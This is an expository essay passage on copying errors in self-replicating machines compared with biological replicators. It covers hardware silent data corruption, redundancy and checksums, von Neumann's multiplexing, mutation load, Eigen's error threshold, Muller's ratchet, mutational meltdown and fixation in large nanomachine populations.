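Google has published the most detailed numbers. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 of every million chips have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss. The industry expects 500 or fewer. About 1,000 of every million chips corrupt data silently. In tests, these chips erred repeatedly, with a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 51 days per chip.

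Averaged over good and bad chips, this comes to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ wrong outputs per chip-hour. The estimate is rough because it uses a median and some defective chips escape detection. The rate was similar on another set of machines. Meta reported six silent corruptions while training a language model on about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, according to the researcher's notes *Silent data corruption*. That is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour, counting only the errors that Meta noticed.

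Large operators find these faults in several ways. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and runs quicker tests alongside normal work. When Google trained Gemini 2.5, its system immediately repeated any training step that looked suspicious and compared checksums from each device. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system repeated about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of those involved real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The other 94% were false alarms, which only required repeating a little work.

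Silent errors also tend to flip several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-center GPU. Fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip events involved just one bit, so a code that corrects only single-bit errors would often fail. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinities or invalid numbers, which software can spot most easily.

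### Faults that redundancy misses

The formula for majority voting assumes that copies fail independently. Suppose each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at a given bit, and a single event has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting that bit in all three. Independent errors make the vote fail about 3 times in a trillion, while the shared event makes it fail 1,000 times in a trillion. Adding more copies doesn't reduce failures from the shared event if it corrupts them too.

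Copies may share a cause of failure, such as a power supply, a building, an administrator or a bug in the copying software. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data center that the attacks of September 2001 destroyed. Its backup across the river took over as planned, but staff could not reach it through the chaos, and eventually it could not keep running unattended. They conclude that adding copies helps little unless the copies also become more independent, for example by using different hardware, software and operators.

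A hash is also limited to showing that a copy matches whatever the machine hashed. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a defective processor that calculated a file's size as zero, so the software skipped the file and never wrote it to the output. A hash of that output would have confirmed that later copies matched it, even though they all lacked the file.

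The same problem can arise when a description comes from a long computation. Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), one wrong value can affect every later step, and some faults distort the parameters without visible signs. Error correction would then preserve the distorted parameters. A machine faces this risk each time it retrains, decompresses or rewrites its description before copying it, but not when it only copies a finished file.

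The source of the reference hash also matters. If each machine computes a new hash from its own stored description, any error that arose during storage becomes part of the new standard, and its offspring will pass every check. Designers can prevent this by having each machine pass on the founder's hash. Its descendants can then detect an accumulated error after any number of generations. A cell has no such reference. Its repair enzymes compare the two strands of DNA with each other, so they cannot find an error once both strands carry it.

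The inherited hash could also be damaged. The machine would then reject correct copies and stop reproducing, but this would not create a variant. A faulty description would pass only if the hash changed to exactly the matching value, which random damage would almost never cause. Someone who deliberately edits the description can replace the hash as well.

### Who checks the checker

A voting circuit or hash checker is also made of parts that fail. Von Neumann considered a circuit that takes a majority vote of three inputs. If each input is wrong with probability η and the circuit itself makes an error with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

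ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. When ε and η are both one in a million, the output is wrong slightly more than once in a million times, so voting doesn't reduce errors. Adding another voting circuit after this one doesn't help, because a machine's final output can't be more reliable than the last part that produces it.

Voting can still stop errors from building up over a long computation. Repeated votes hold the error rate near ε if ε is below 1/6, but above that the output drifts towards being right only half the time. The 1/6 limit assumes the best possible conditions. Von Neumann's full design needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for each additional step in the computation. With 160 steps, it would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts as the original machine.

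His better solution, *multiplexing*, carries each signal on a bundle of many wires, so that no single part decides the result. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, further circuits push the bundle back towards all on or all off. The design also shuffles the wires, so that the same parts do not keep reinforcing one another's errors.

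With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, the chance of a malfunction in one operation falls steeply as the bundles grow. These are the corrected figures from a 2010 edition of the lectures:

| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. Modern parts are far more reliable, so they need much less redundancy. The principle still holds that a system can be made reliable with enough parts that are fairly reliable and do not fail together, so it needs neither a perfect part to oversee the others nor an endless series of checkers.

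Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant, independent error rate unrealistic. He expected failures to depend on the inputs, on past events and on the individual part. Google's defective chips fail in this way, which is a reason to repeat a check on a different chip.

A replicator's description also includes the instructions for building its checker, so an error in those instructions could switch off checking in later generations, much as a mutator gene raises a cell's mutation rate. But the error would first have to get past the parent's working checker, and a separate check elsewhere could still stop it.

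### Machines and organisms compared

The hardware figures give a more realistic estimate of U than 10⁻⁷⁶. Suppose a machine spends an hour checking a copy of the 10¹³-bit file. The chance that an average chip gives a wrong output in that hour is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Most wrong outputs would make the hashes disagree and lead only to more copying, so the chance of accepting a bad copy should be lower. If the new machine repeats the check on its own chip before it starts work, an error survives only if both checks fail, which lowers the upper limit to about 7 × 10⁻¹³.

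| Replicator | Length of description | U |
|---|---|---|
| Typical RNA virus | 10,000 bases | 0.1 |
| *E. coli* | 4.6 million bases | 0.0009 |
| Human | 3.1 billion bases | 37 |
| Machine, no checks | 10¹³ bits | 10 |
| Machine, one check | 10¹³ bits | below about 10⁻⁶ |
| Machine, two independent checks | 10¹³ bits | below about 10⁻¹² |

Even with only one check, the machine makes at least several hundred times fewer errors per copy than *E. coli*, although its description is about a million times longer, counting each base as two bits. At the human error rate per base, a description this long would pick up about 60,000 errors per generation.

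The machine figures assume that the reference hashes are good and that no fault affects both checks. If a software bug makes both checkers accept a bad copy once in a billion copies, U cannot fall below about 10⁻⁹, however good the chips are. Nobody has measured such a rate for self-replicating machines, so the last row of the table is a target for a careful design, not an observed value.

The averages also hide large differences between machines. A machine with a defective chip has about an 8 × 10⁻⁴ chance of a wrong output during its hour of checking, close to the error rate of *E. coli*. Without a second check, bad copies would come mostly from a few such machines. Their offspring, if built with sound chips, would inherit any errors the defect had put into their description, but not the defect itself.

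## Mutation load, error thresholds and meltdown

Copying errors lower a population's average reproductive success and limit the length of the description that selection can preserve. In a small population, they can also accumulate until the population dies out. The formulas that biologists use for these effects apply to machines as well.

### Mutation load

The mutation load is the fraction of average reproductive success that a population loses to harmful mutations. Harmless errors don't contribute to it, so U here means the expected number of harmful errors per copy.

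Consider a large asexual population in which a share p of individuals carry no harmful mutations. Set their fitness at 1 and call the population's average fitness W. A fraction e^(−U) of their offspring are also free of harmful mutations. If mutations never reverse earlier ones, the share in the next generation is

p × e^(−U) / W.

Selection raises this share and mutation lowers it. When the two balance, the share stays at p, which requires W = e^(−U). Therefore

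load = 1 − e^(−U).

This formula does not include s, the harm that each mutation does. Every generation adds U mutations per individual, and selection removes about a fraction s of existing mutations, so the average individual carries U/s of them. If U is 0.1 and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, individuals carry ten on average. If each reduces fitness by 10%, they carry one. Either way, they lose about 10% of their fitness. If every mutation is fatal, no survivor carries any, but 9.5% of offspring die immediately, and the load is the same.

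*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) calls this the Haldane–Muller principle and notes that it holds in many cases but not all. In sexual organisms with two copies of each gene, the loss per gene is between one and two times the mutation rate in eggs and sperm (Lynch and Gabriel, 1990, *Mutation Load and the Survival of Small Populations*). The load takes roughly a few times 1/s generations to build up. For mutations as mild as the average one in Liu and Zhang's yeast, 1/s is about 1,700.

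| Replicator | U | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, two independent checks | 10⁻¹² | one part in a trillion |
| About the rate of *E. coli* | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Typical RNA virus | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| One harmful error per copy | 1 | 63% |
| Machine, no checks | 10 | 99.995% |

These figures treat every error as harmful, so they are upper limits. They also assume that errors are equally likely in every copy. Wang, Zhang and Chang (2026) argue in the opinion article *Rethinking viral evolution* that some copies of a viral genome pick up far more errors than others. The load would then be lower for the same U, because more copies would have no errors. If error counts followed a geometric distribution with an average of one, half of all copies would have no errors and the load would be 50% instead of 63%.

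A population can survive a large load if its members have enough offspring. To replace themselves, mutation-free parents must each produce more than e (about 2.7) offspring when U is 1, and about 22,000 when U is 10.

### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how much information a population can preserve when its members copy themselves inaccurately. In the simplest version of his model, one sequence reproduces A times as fast as all the others, which are equally fit. Its perfect copies make up a fraction Q of its offspring, so it replaces itself at the rate AQ, while the mutants as a group replace themselves at the rate 1. The best sequence therefore persists only if

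AQ > 1.

Since Q is about e^(−uL), taking logarithms gives a limit on the length of the description:

L < ln(A) / u.

If the best sequence has a tenfold advantage and u is 0.001, the limit is 2.303 / 0.001, or about 2,300 sites. Below the limit, the best sequence's share of the population settles at (AQ − 1)/(A − 1):

| Length | Perfect copies (Q) | Share of the best sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 56% |
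| 1,000 | 37% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 4% |
| 2,300 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 2,400 | 9% | 0 |

The best sequence's share of the population falls gradually as the error rate rises and reaches zero at the error threshold. Beyond the threshold, mutants displace the best sequence even though they reproduce only a tenth as fast, because more than nine-tenths of its offspring are mutants.

The limit on description length depends on the logarithm of the advantage A, so raising A from 10 to 100 only doubles it. Halving the error rate would do the same. The limit creates a problem for theories of the origin of life. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the error rate without proofreading at 10⁻² to 10⁻³ per site, which limits sequences to about 100 to 1,000 sites. As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels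 of selection* (2011) explains, such a sequence may be too short to encode error-correcting enzymes, and without those enzymes it cannot get longer. Machines avoid this paradox because an engineer can build error correction into the first one.

### What the threshold assumes

The formula depends heavily on assuming that one sequence is best and all the others are equally fit. According to *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017), the inverse relationship between length and error rate need not hold when fitness varies in other ways. The model also leaves out sex, and its fitness values do not change as types become common or rare.

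Assuming an infinite population is another simplification. In a finite one, chance will eventually eliminate the best sequence even when the error rate is below the threshold. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), which applies the error threshold to simple abstract computers, notes that the expected time to this loss grows by several orders of magnitude once the error rate drops below the threshold.

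Biologists have argued most about lethal mutations, which the simple model omits. Wilke cited a proof by Wagner and Krall that no threshold exists if some mutants cannot reproduce. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007) replied in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* that in this proof genotypes form a single line and each can mutate only to its neighbour. The two argue that a threshold can exist when sequences can mutate at any site, as real ones can.

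A small change to Eigen's model supports them. Suppose errors at 40% of the sites are fatal, both to the best sequence and to its mutants. Those errors reduce both groups' reproduction by the same factor, so only the other 60% of sites count towards the limit. In the earlier example, the limit rises from about 2,300 sites to about 3,800. The threshold disappears only if errors at every site are fatal, because then there are no living mutants to take over.

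### Extinction and the evidence from viruses

A population can survive past its error threshold. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, illustrate this with two types. Type 1 leaves three offspring and type 2 leaves two, but type 1's offspring are twice as likely to be mutants. Mutants of type 1 become type 2, and mutants of type 2 die. When type 2's mutation rate is 25%, type 1's is 50%, and each type leaves 1.5 unmutated offspring. If mutation rates rise further, type 2 replaces type 1, although type 1 is more fertile. The population survives until type 2's mutation rate reaches 50%, when its members only just replace themselves. Biologists call the success of a less fertile but more robust type *survival of the flattest*, which a later section covers with experiments on programs.

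This distinction matters for antiviral drugs that work by causing mutations. Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001), in *RNA virus error catastrophe*, presented experiments with one such drug, ribavirin, as a direct test of the error threshold. Several later authors rejected that interpretation. Eigen's model tracks only the shares of different types, so it cannot predict when the number of viruses will fall to zero. A virus dies out when even its best type leaves fewer than one surviving offspring on average, whether or not it has passed an error threshold. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest and natural selection* reaches the same conclusion and treats the threshold as a case of selection for robustness.

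According to Bull and colleagues, no experiment had clearly demonstrated an error threshold by 2005. *In-Host HEV Quasispecies Evolution Shows the Limits of Mutagenic Antiviral Treatments* describes a later case that looks more like one, a hepatitis E infection treated with three courses of ribavirin. For more than three years the same sequence stayed the most common, at 25–44% of the virus population. By day 1,358 a different one had replaced it, at about 60%. From day 1,414 onwards each sample had a new most common sequence, which made up only 4–6% of the population, yet the virus survived and had stopped responding to higher doses. This is roughly what passing the threshold without extinction would look like. But the drug, the patient's immune system and breaks in treatment could all have favoured new variants too, so the case is suggestive at best.

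The error rate alone cannot establish the claim that RNA viruses normally live close to the threshold, because the threshold also depends on the size of the advantage, which is not well known. With u at 10⁻⁵, a tenfold advantage allows 230,000 sites, far more than the 10,000 or so in a typical RNA virus, but a 10% advantage allows only 9,500.

### Muller's ratchet

In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller described a further danger, which finite asexual populations face even well below the error threshold. If the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations by chance leave no offspring with equally few, the population loses that group permanently, because the remaining members cannot produce offspring with fewer mutations than their own. The next-best group is now the best, and chance can remove it too. This process is called *Muller's ratchet*, and each loss is called a click.

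The size of the best group largely determines how often this happens. At the balance between mutation and selection, the number of harmful mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with an average of U/s. The share with none is then e^(−U/s), and in a population of N individuals the best group contains

N e^(−U/s).

With N at 1,000,000, U at 0.1 and s at 0.01, this is 1,000,000 × e^(−10), or about 45 individuals.

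Haigh's original analysis in 1978 treated the size of the least-loaded group, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations, as decisive. *Loss of least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis* (2008) showed that s, the strength of selection against each mutation, also matters separately, and *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2012) explained the ratchet's speed in terms of the group's size multiplied by s. Chance can eliminate a group of 45 in about 45 generations, while selection takes about 1/s, or 100, generations to restore the group after chance has shrunk it, so the ratchet clicks often. The product here is 0.45, and clicks become rare only when it is well above 1.

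Unlike the load, the ratchet is very sensitive to how harmful each mutation is. If s rises to 0.1, the best group grows from 45 to about 368,000. Halving U instead raises it to about 6,700. A population would have to be nearly 150 times larger to get that same protection from size alone.

Several processes can slow or stop the ratchet. Sex lets two parents produce a child with fewer harmful mutations than either has. Mutations can also reverse earlier damage or compensate for it. *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* adds that a description of limited length has fewer undamaged sites left after each click, so new damage becomes rarer. The ratchet had almost stopped by the end of the simulations.

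### Mutational meltdown

The usual models of the ratchet keep the population the same size however unfit its members become. Lynch, Burger and colleagues (1993) removed this assumption in *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations*. In their model each adult produces R offspring, a newborn with n harmful mutations survives with probability (1 − s)^n, and the environment supports at most K adults.

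The population starts without harmful mutations and declines in three phases. At first its members are nearly identical, so selection removes few mutations and they build up quickly. As individuals come to differ more, selection removes more of the mutations, and the build-up slows to a steady rate. The third phase begins when average survival falls to 1/R. Adults then leave fewer than one surviving offspring each, so the population shrinks. Drift is stronger in a smaller population, so harmful mutations accumulate faster, which shrinks the population further. Lynch and colleagues call this spiral a *mutational meltdown*.

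They mostly used one new harmful mutation per individual in each generation, with each mutation reducing survival by 2.5%. At these values, selection prevents only about 42% of new mutations from accumulating in a population of 100, and 67% in a population of 10,000. After about 91 mutations, survival falls to one in ten, so an adult with ten offspring only just replaces itself. By their formulas, a population of 10,000 would reach that point after roughly 200 generations. At such a high mutation rate, raising K from 32 to 2,048 lengthened the time to extinction by only about half. When the mutation rate U is below 0.1, the time to extinction grows roughly in proportion to K.

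Evidence for meltdown outside models is mixed. Lynch and Gabriel pointed to laboratory cultures of *Paramecium* that died out after fairly predictable numbers of divisions. Cultures kept as a single cell lasted 142 divisions on average, while those kept as 15 parallel lines lasted 386. But chromosome loss could also cause such deaths. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* found a similar pattern in a related organism and considered chromosome gains and losses a more likely cause than small mutations alone.

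*Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* calculated that the ratchet should have wiped out the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces without sex, within a few thousand years. The species appears to be older than that, so either the estimates of its age or mutation rate are wrong, or something is slowing the ratchet. The theory shows that meltdown can happen, but its predicted dates depend on the rates and effects of mutations, which biologists know only roughly.

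### The same formulas with machine error rates

The table shows how much depends on checking, using the 10¹³-bit file from the comparison of machines and organisms. It assumes that there are a million machines, that the best description has a tenfold advantage, and that each error reduces fitness by 1%.

| Copying method | U | Load | Longest description, in bits | Machines carrying an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
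| No checks | 10 | 99.995% | 2 × 10¹² | all |
| One check | 10⁻⁶ | one in a million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 100 |
| Two independent checks | 10⁻¹² | one in a trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.0001 on average |

Without checks, the file is about four times too long to maintain. If every error did harm, its best version would need a more than 22,000-fold advantage to survive. With two checks, the load almost disappears, and the length limit is about two trillion times the size of the file. In practice, storage space or copying time would limit the description long before copying errors did, provided the error rate per bit stayed the same as the description grew.

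The ratchet also nearly stops. With two checks, a faulty copy appears in the whole population about once in a million generations. Its descendants would then have to displace nearly a million fitter machines for the ratchet to click. Drift could spread a faulty copy more easily through a group of ten, but the first error in such a group would take about 100 billion generations to appear.

Meltdown becomes similarly remote. If each machine can make ten copies, about 230 errors that each cut survival by 1% would bring average survival down to one in ten, so each machine would only just replace itself. At 10⁻¹² errors per copy, a line of descent would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ generations to accumulate that many errors, even if selection removed none. If a software bug kept U at 10⁻⁹, it would still take hundreds of billions of generations.

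Machines can also break the ratchet's central assumption, that a lost description cannot come back. If someone keeps a good copy of the original, a damaged population can restart from it.

Existing variants still compete when copying is accurate, as the earlier example of a fast and a slow type showed. Accurate copying even helps selection preserve small advantages. A type withstands copying errors if AQ exceeds 1, so when Q is almost exactly 1, errors cannot displace a type with an advantage above about one part in a trillion, although drift still can.

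Near-perfect copying also cuts off the supply of helpful mutations. The 2026 study *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations than by deleterious mutation accumulation* distinguishes meltdown from "mutational drought", in which a shrinking population produces too few new mutations to adapt, and concludes that drought is the larger danger. A population of machines with near-perfect copying has this shortage at any size. If its environment changes and none of its existing variants can cope, a designer or some other source of directed change must supply one that can.

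### Brittle programs and robust organisms

The formulas use the number of errors, but an error's effect depends on the description being copied. Organisms tolerate many copying errors. Even in vesicular stomatitis virus, whose compact genome has little spare sequence, only about 60% of spontaneous mutations are harmful, according to *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses*.

Computer programs are often more brittle. Harris writes that nearly all possible programs would crash or loop forever, but that describes programs chosen at random, and one wrong bit in a working program leaves the rest intact. The effect depends on where the error falls. An error in an unused instruction does nothing, while one in the startup code may be fatal. In a compressed file, one wrong bit can corrupt much of what follows.

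A brittle description therefore needs more accurate copying than a genome does. A human egg or sperm has about 37 new mutations and usually works. If half of all errors in a program were fatal, a copy with 37 errors would have about a 1 in 137 billion chance of working.

Brittleness has some advantages for the population as a whole. It doesn't raise the load, which is the same for fatal errors as for mild ones. It also protects against the ratchet, because a machine that dies at once cannot pass on its damage. Lynch and colleagues found that the mutations that destroy a population fastest are usually those that reduce survival by 10% or less, since these are mild enough to spread but harmful enough to add up. But brittleness also makes evolution through copying errors less likely, because a machine with a fatal error leaves no descendants for selection to act on.

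If every copying error were fatal, a population could die out from these errors only if all its members failed in the same generation. Independent errors would almost never cause that in a large population. A faulty update that reached every machine at once could, but these formulas cover only independent failures.

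## Generation time, population size and the pace of change

Mutation load and the error threshold depend on how many errors each copy contains. A population's rate of change also depends on its size and on how often its members copy themselves.

### Three rates

Dividing the per-copy error rate, U, by the generation time gives the number of errors that a single line of descent accumulates per year. Multiplying U by the number of copies a population makes in a generation gives the population's supply of new mutants.

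Replicators can rank differently by errors per copy and errors per year. A human egg or sperm has about 40,000 times as many new errors as a copy of *E. coli*. But a line of bacteria that divided once an hour would collect about eight errors a year, while a human line with 30-year generations collects just over one.

A large population can produce many mutations even when each line changes slowly. At 75 new mutations per child, the eight billion people alive today were born with about 600 billion new mutations. If these were spread evenly over the genome, every possible single-base change would have arisen about 65 times. According to Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap (2016), in *Mechanisms of viral mutation*, HIV produces every possible single-base change within one patient every day. Resistance to AZT, the first approved HIV drug, therefore appeared quickly. Combinations of drugs work much better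 because the virus needs several particular mutations together to resist them.

How common a variant becomes depends on selection and chance as well as on these rates. In HIV, the outermost part of the envelope protein varies more than any other region, because the immune system keeps favouring new versions of it. Yet Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap report that it mutates about a third as often as other regions.

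### When a change becomes universal

A mutation is *fixed* when every member of the population carries it. Neutral mutations, which have no effect on reproduction, become fixed at a rate that does not depend on population size.

Take an asexual population with a constant N members. Each generation, Nu new mutations arise at a given site. In the distant future, everyone alive will descend from just one of today's members, and if nobody has an advantage, each has a 1/N chance of being that ancestor. The rate at which neutral mutations become fixed is therefore

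K = Nu × 1/N = u.

A larger population produces more neutral mutations, but each is proportionally less likely to spread to everyone.

Kimura's *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968) used this result to explain why mammalian genomes seemed to change so quickly. Comparisons of proteins suggested that mammals had replaced about one base somewhere in the genome every two years, but an earlier estimate of how much selection a species can withstand allowed only one replacement every 300 generations. Kimura concluded that most of the replacements must be neutral or nearly so, since chance can fix such mutations without any deaths from selection.

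Fixation by chance is slow. In an asexual population, a neutral mutation that becomes fixed takes about 2N generations on average. *Frail Hypotheses in Evolutionary Biology* notes that the standard theory ignores repeats of the same mutation during this time. In a population of 100,000 animals with a u of 10⁻⁸, there would be well over a hundred repeats. Ignoring them is safer when copying is more accurate. For a million machines that each copy 10¹³ bits with a U of 10⁻¹², the chance of any repeat is about two in ten trillion.

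Helpful mutations are more likely to become fixed, but chance still eliminates most of them while they are rare. Suppose each carrier leaves a random number of offspring, averaging 1 + s, and let π be the chance that a new mutant's line survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, this means that

1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π).

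When s is small, the solution is approximately π = 2s. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) gives the example of mutations with a 3% advantage, of which about 6% reach fixation and the rest disappear. If the effective population size N_e is smaller than N, the chance of fixation falls to about 2s × N_e/N, as *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters* explains.

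Unlike neutral changes, helpful ones become fixed more often in larger populations. Suppose one copying error in a million gives a 3% advantage. In a population of a million with a U of 0.001, about the rate of *E. coli*, such a mutation would begin spreading toward fixation about once every 17,000 generations. For a million machines with a U of 10⁻¹², the wait would be about 17 trillion generations. With 10¹⁵ of these machines, it would fall back to about 17,000, so a large enough population can make up for the rarity of errors.

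### From one replicator to 10³⁰

Machine populations could grow very large in little time. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, cite a 1986 design by Eric Drexler for a microscopic replicator with up to a billion atoms. Working at a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. There would be over 68 billion replicators after 36 doublings, or ten hours, and about 10³⁰ after 100 doublings, or about 28 hours.

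Every machine except the first is a copy, so the population has carried out about 10³⁰ copying events. Suppose U is 10⁻²⁰, far below the 10⁻¹² that was the target for a machine with two independent checks. No machine is more than 100 copies away from the founder, so a single line of descent expects at most

100 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁸ changes.

The population as a whole expects

10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰ faulty copies.

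| U | Changes expected in one line | Faulty copies in the population | First faulty copy expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 10²⁷ | 3 hours |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 11 hours |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 18 hours |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁸ | about 1 | 28 hours |

If U is 10⁻²⁰, the first faulty copy will probably appear when the population reaches about 10²⁰. If the error is harmless, that copy will have more than ten billion descendants by the end. Later faulty copies and their descendants would bring the number of machines carrying a change to about 200 billion. An engineer who inspected a billion random machines would still almost certainly find no errors. A lineage can therefore be extremely stable while the population contains many rare variants, and testing a sample will not rule them out.

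The population would still lack most possible variants. A 10¹³-bit description has 10¹³ possible single-bit changes, a thousand times the number of faulty copies. If errors were single flipped bits spread evenly over the description, any particular change would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having occurred.

In a comment on *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, an online proposal for preventing mutation in tiny machines, Thomas Kwa suggests that error correction could make errors so rare that fewer than one would occur among all the nanobots ever built. For 10³⁰ machines, this would require a U below 10⁻³⁰. A good hash misses errors far less often than that, but a bug shared by all the checkers could easily keep U above that level.

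### Copying from a copy or from a master

Errors add up when each machine copies its parent's description. If U is the mean number of errors per copy, the chance that a line has no errors after t generations is e^(−tU). With U at 0.001, only 37% of lines are error-free after 1,000 generations. If every machine instead copied directly from one verified master, 99.9% would be error-free however many generations had passed. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme that measures a machine's likeness to its parent separately from its likeness to the original ancestor. Each machine in a chain of copies can be very similar to its parent even after the line has lost its likeness to the ancestor.

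Viruses copy their genomes by two methods. In "stamping machine" replication, a virus makes all its offspring in a cell from templates made from the infecting genome. In geometric replication, the new genomes also serve as templates. To find out which method poliovirus uses, Schulte, Draghi and colleagues (2015), in *Experimentally guided models reveal replication principles that shape the mutation distribution*, measured viral RNA and finished virus particles at intervals during infection, then fitted a simulation to the results. Offspring leaving a cell were about five generations removed from the virus that entered it, so errors had several chances to accumulate. *The evolutionary dynamics of viruses* cites an estimate that turnip mosaic virus, by contrast, produces about 93% of its genomes by the stamping method.

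The drawback of a single template is that the number of copies grows only linearly. In the 28 hours that a chain takes to reach 10³⁰ machines, one master working at the same speed would make 100.

Machines can avoid much of this delay by building bodies locally from descriptions sent from elsewhere. In the *broadcast architecture* that Freitas and Merkle favour, a central computer sends instructions to all the replicators, which store no plans themselves. *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* proposes a hierarchy in which each machine gets its description from a master one level up and cannot copy it for others at its own level. If each master supplied 1,000 machines, ten levels would be enough for 10³⁰ machines, and no description would be more than ten copies from the top.

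One commenter objected that this only moves the problem up a level, because a master can mutate too. The proposer replied that the top machines would be few and large, and so easier to watch or destroy, but also concluded that checksums would probably be enough. If every machine in a chain checks its description against the founder's hash, errors do not build up, which provides much of the benefit of a master.

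Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015), in *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed*, worked out how a master affects the neutral rate. In one of their models, a hub supplies copies to all the other sites and none of them ever sends a copy back. If nothing ever replaces the hub, K is zero. New mutations then arise only at the outer sites, where they have no lasting descendants. If the hub sometimes replaces itself with a new copy, any mutation in that copy eventually spreads to everyone. K is then

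K = N × u × (share of all replacements that happen at the hub).

With 1,000 sites and half of all replacements at the hub, neutral changes become fixed 500 times faster than in a well-mixed population. A master therefore slows change only if people or machines seldom recopy it, or check it very carefully when they do. An undetected fault in the master is also far more serious than one in an ordinary machine, because it reaches the whole population.

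### Fast replicators and slow probes

Storage errors matter more when machines rarely reproduce. Drexler's replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, while an interstellar probe might copy itself only once every 300 years. Suppose each machine stores five copies of a 10¹³-bit description and repairs them daily by majority vote. Each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping per year, and copying adds 10⁻¹² errors per generation.

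| Errors expected in one line of descent per year | Copies every 1,000 seconds | Copies every 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| From copying | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| From storage | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The fast replicator gets about 40 times as many errors from copying as from storage. The probe gets over 200,000 times as many from storage as from copying, so its designers would gain almost nothing by making the copier more accurate and should focus on storage instead. With three stored copies rather than five, the probe would get a wrong bit about every 12 years on average.

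Checking each copy against the founder's hash would stop nearly all storage errors from reaching the offspring. But a probe with no intact copy left could be light-years from a replacement, so it might have to stop reproducing.

In calendar time, selection is also much slower among probes. A type with a 10% advantage needs about 50 generations to grow from 1% of a population to 54%, as in the earlier example of a fast and a slow type. Fifty generations take 14 hours at 1,000 seconds per generation and 15,000 years at 300 years per generation.

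### Running out of resources

Fast replicators cannot keep doubling for long. If each of Drexler's machines contained a billion carbon atoms, their total mass would match the Earth's after about 138 doublings. The roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe would allow only about 236 doublings.

Yudkowsky uses this limit to argue that self-replicating nanomachines would evolve very little. Evolution needs many generations, but the machines would soon run out of material. After that, new ones could appear only if old ones died and freed up material. For evolution to continue, a substantial fraction of the population must therefore die and be replaced again and again, because competition for limited resources is not enough. He suggests that if durable machines consumed the whole Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

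Selection spreads small advantages slowly. Over 100 doublings, a variant with a 3% advantage that was present from the start would become only about 19 times more common relative to the others. Yudkowsky gives 768 generations as the time such a variant takes to spread, which matches the approximate formula 2 ln(N)/s for a population (N) of 100,000 and an advantage (s) of 0.03. For 10³⁰ machines, the same formula gives about 4,600 generations.

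How long that takes depends on how quickly the machines are replaced once growth stops. If 1% wear out each year, replacing the equivalent of the whole population takes a century, so 4,600 generations take 460,000 years. If half are replaced every day, the same number of generations takes about 25 years. Each generation also produces another 10³⁰ copies, including 10¹⁰ faulty ones if U is 10⁻²⁰. We can therefore infer little from the resource limit about replicators that often destroy one another, or about programs that people constantly delete and restart.

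### A single harmful step

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay makes a stronger objection. Suppose engineers build nanomachines that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If one mutation leaves a machine's offspring without a working stop circuit, they will keep multiplying after all the others stop. This takes only one step of selection, not hundreds of generations or a complex new adaptation.

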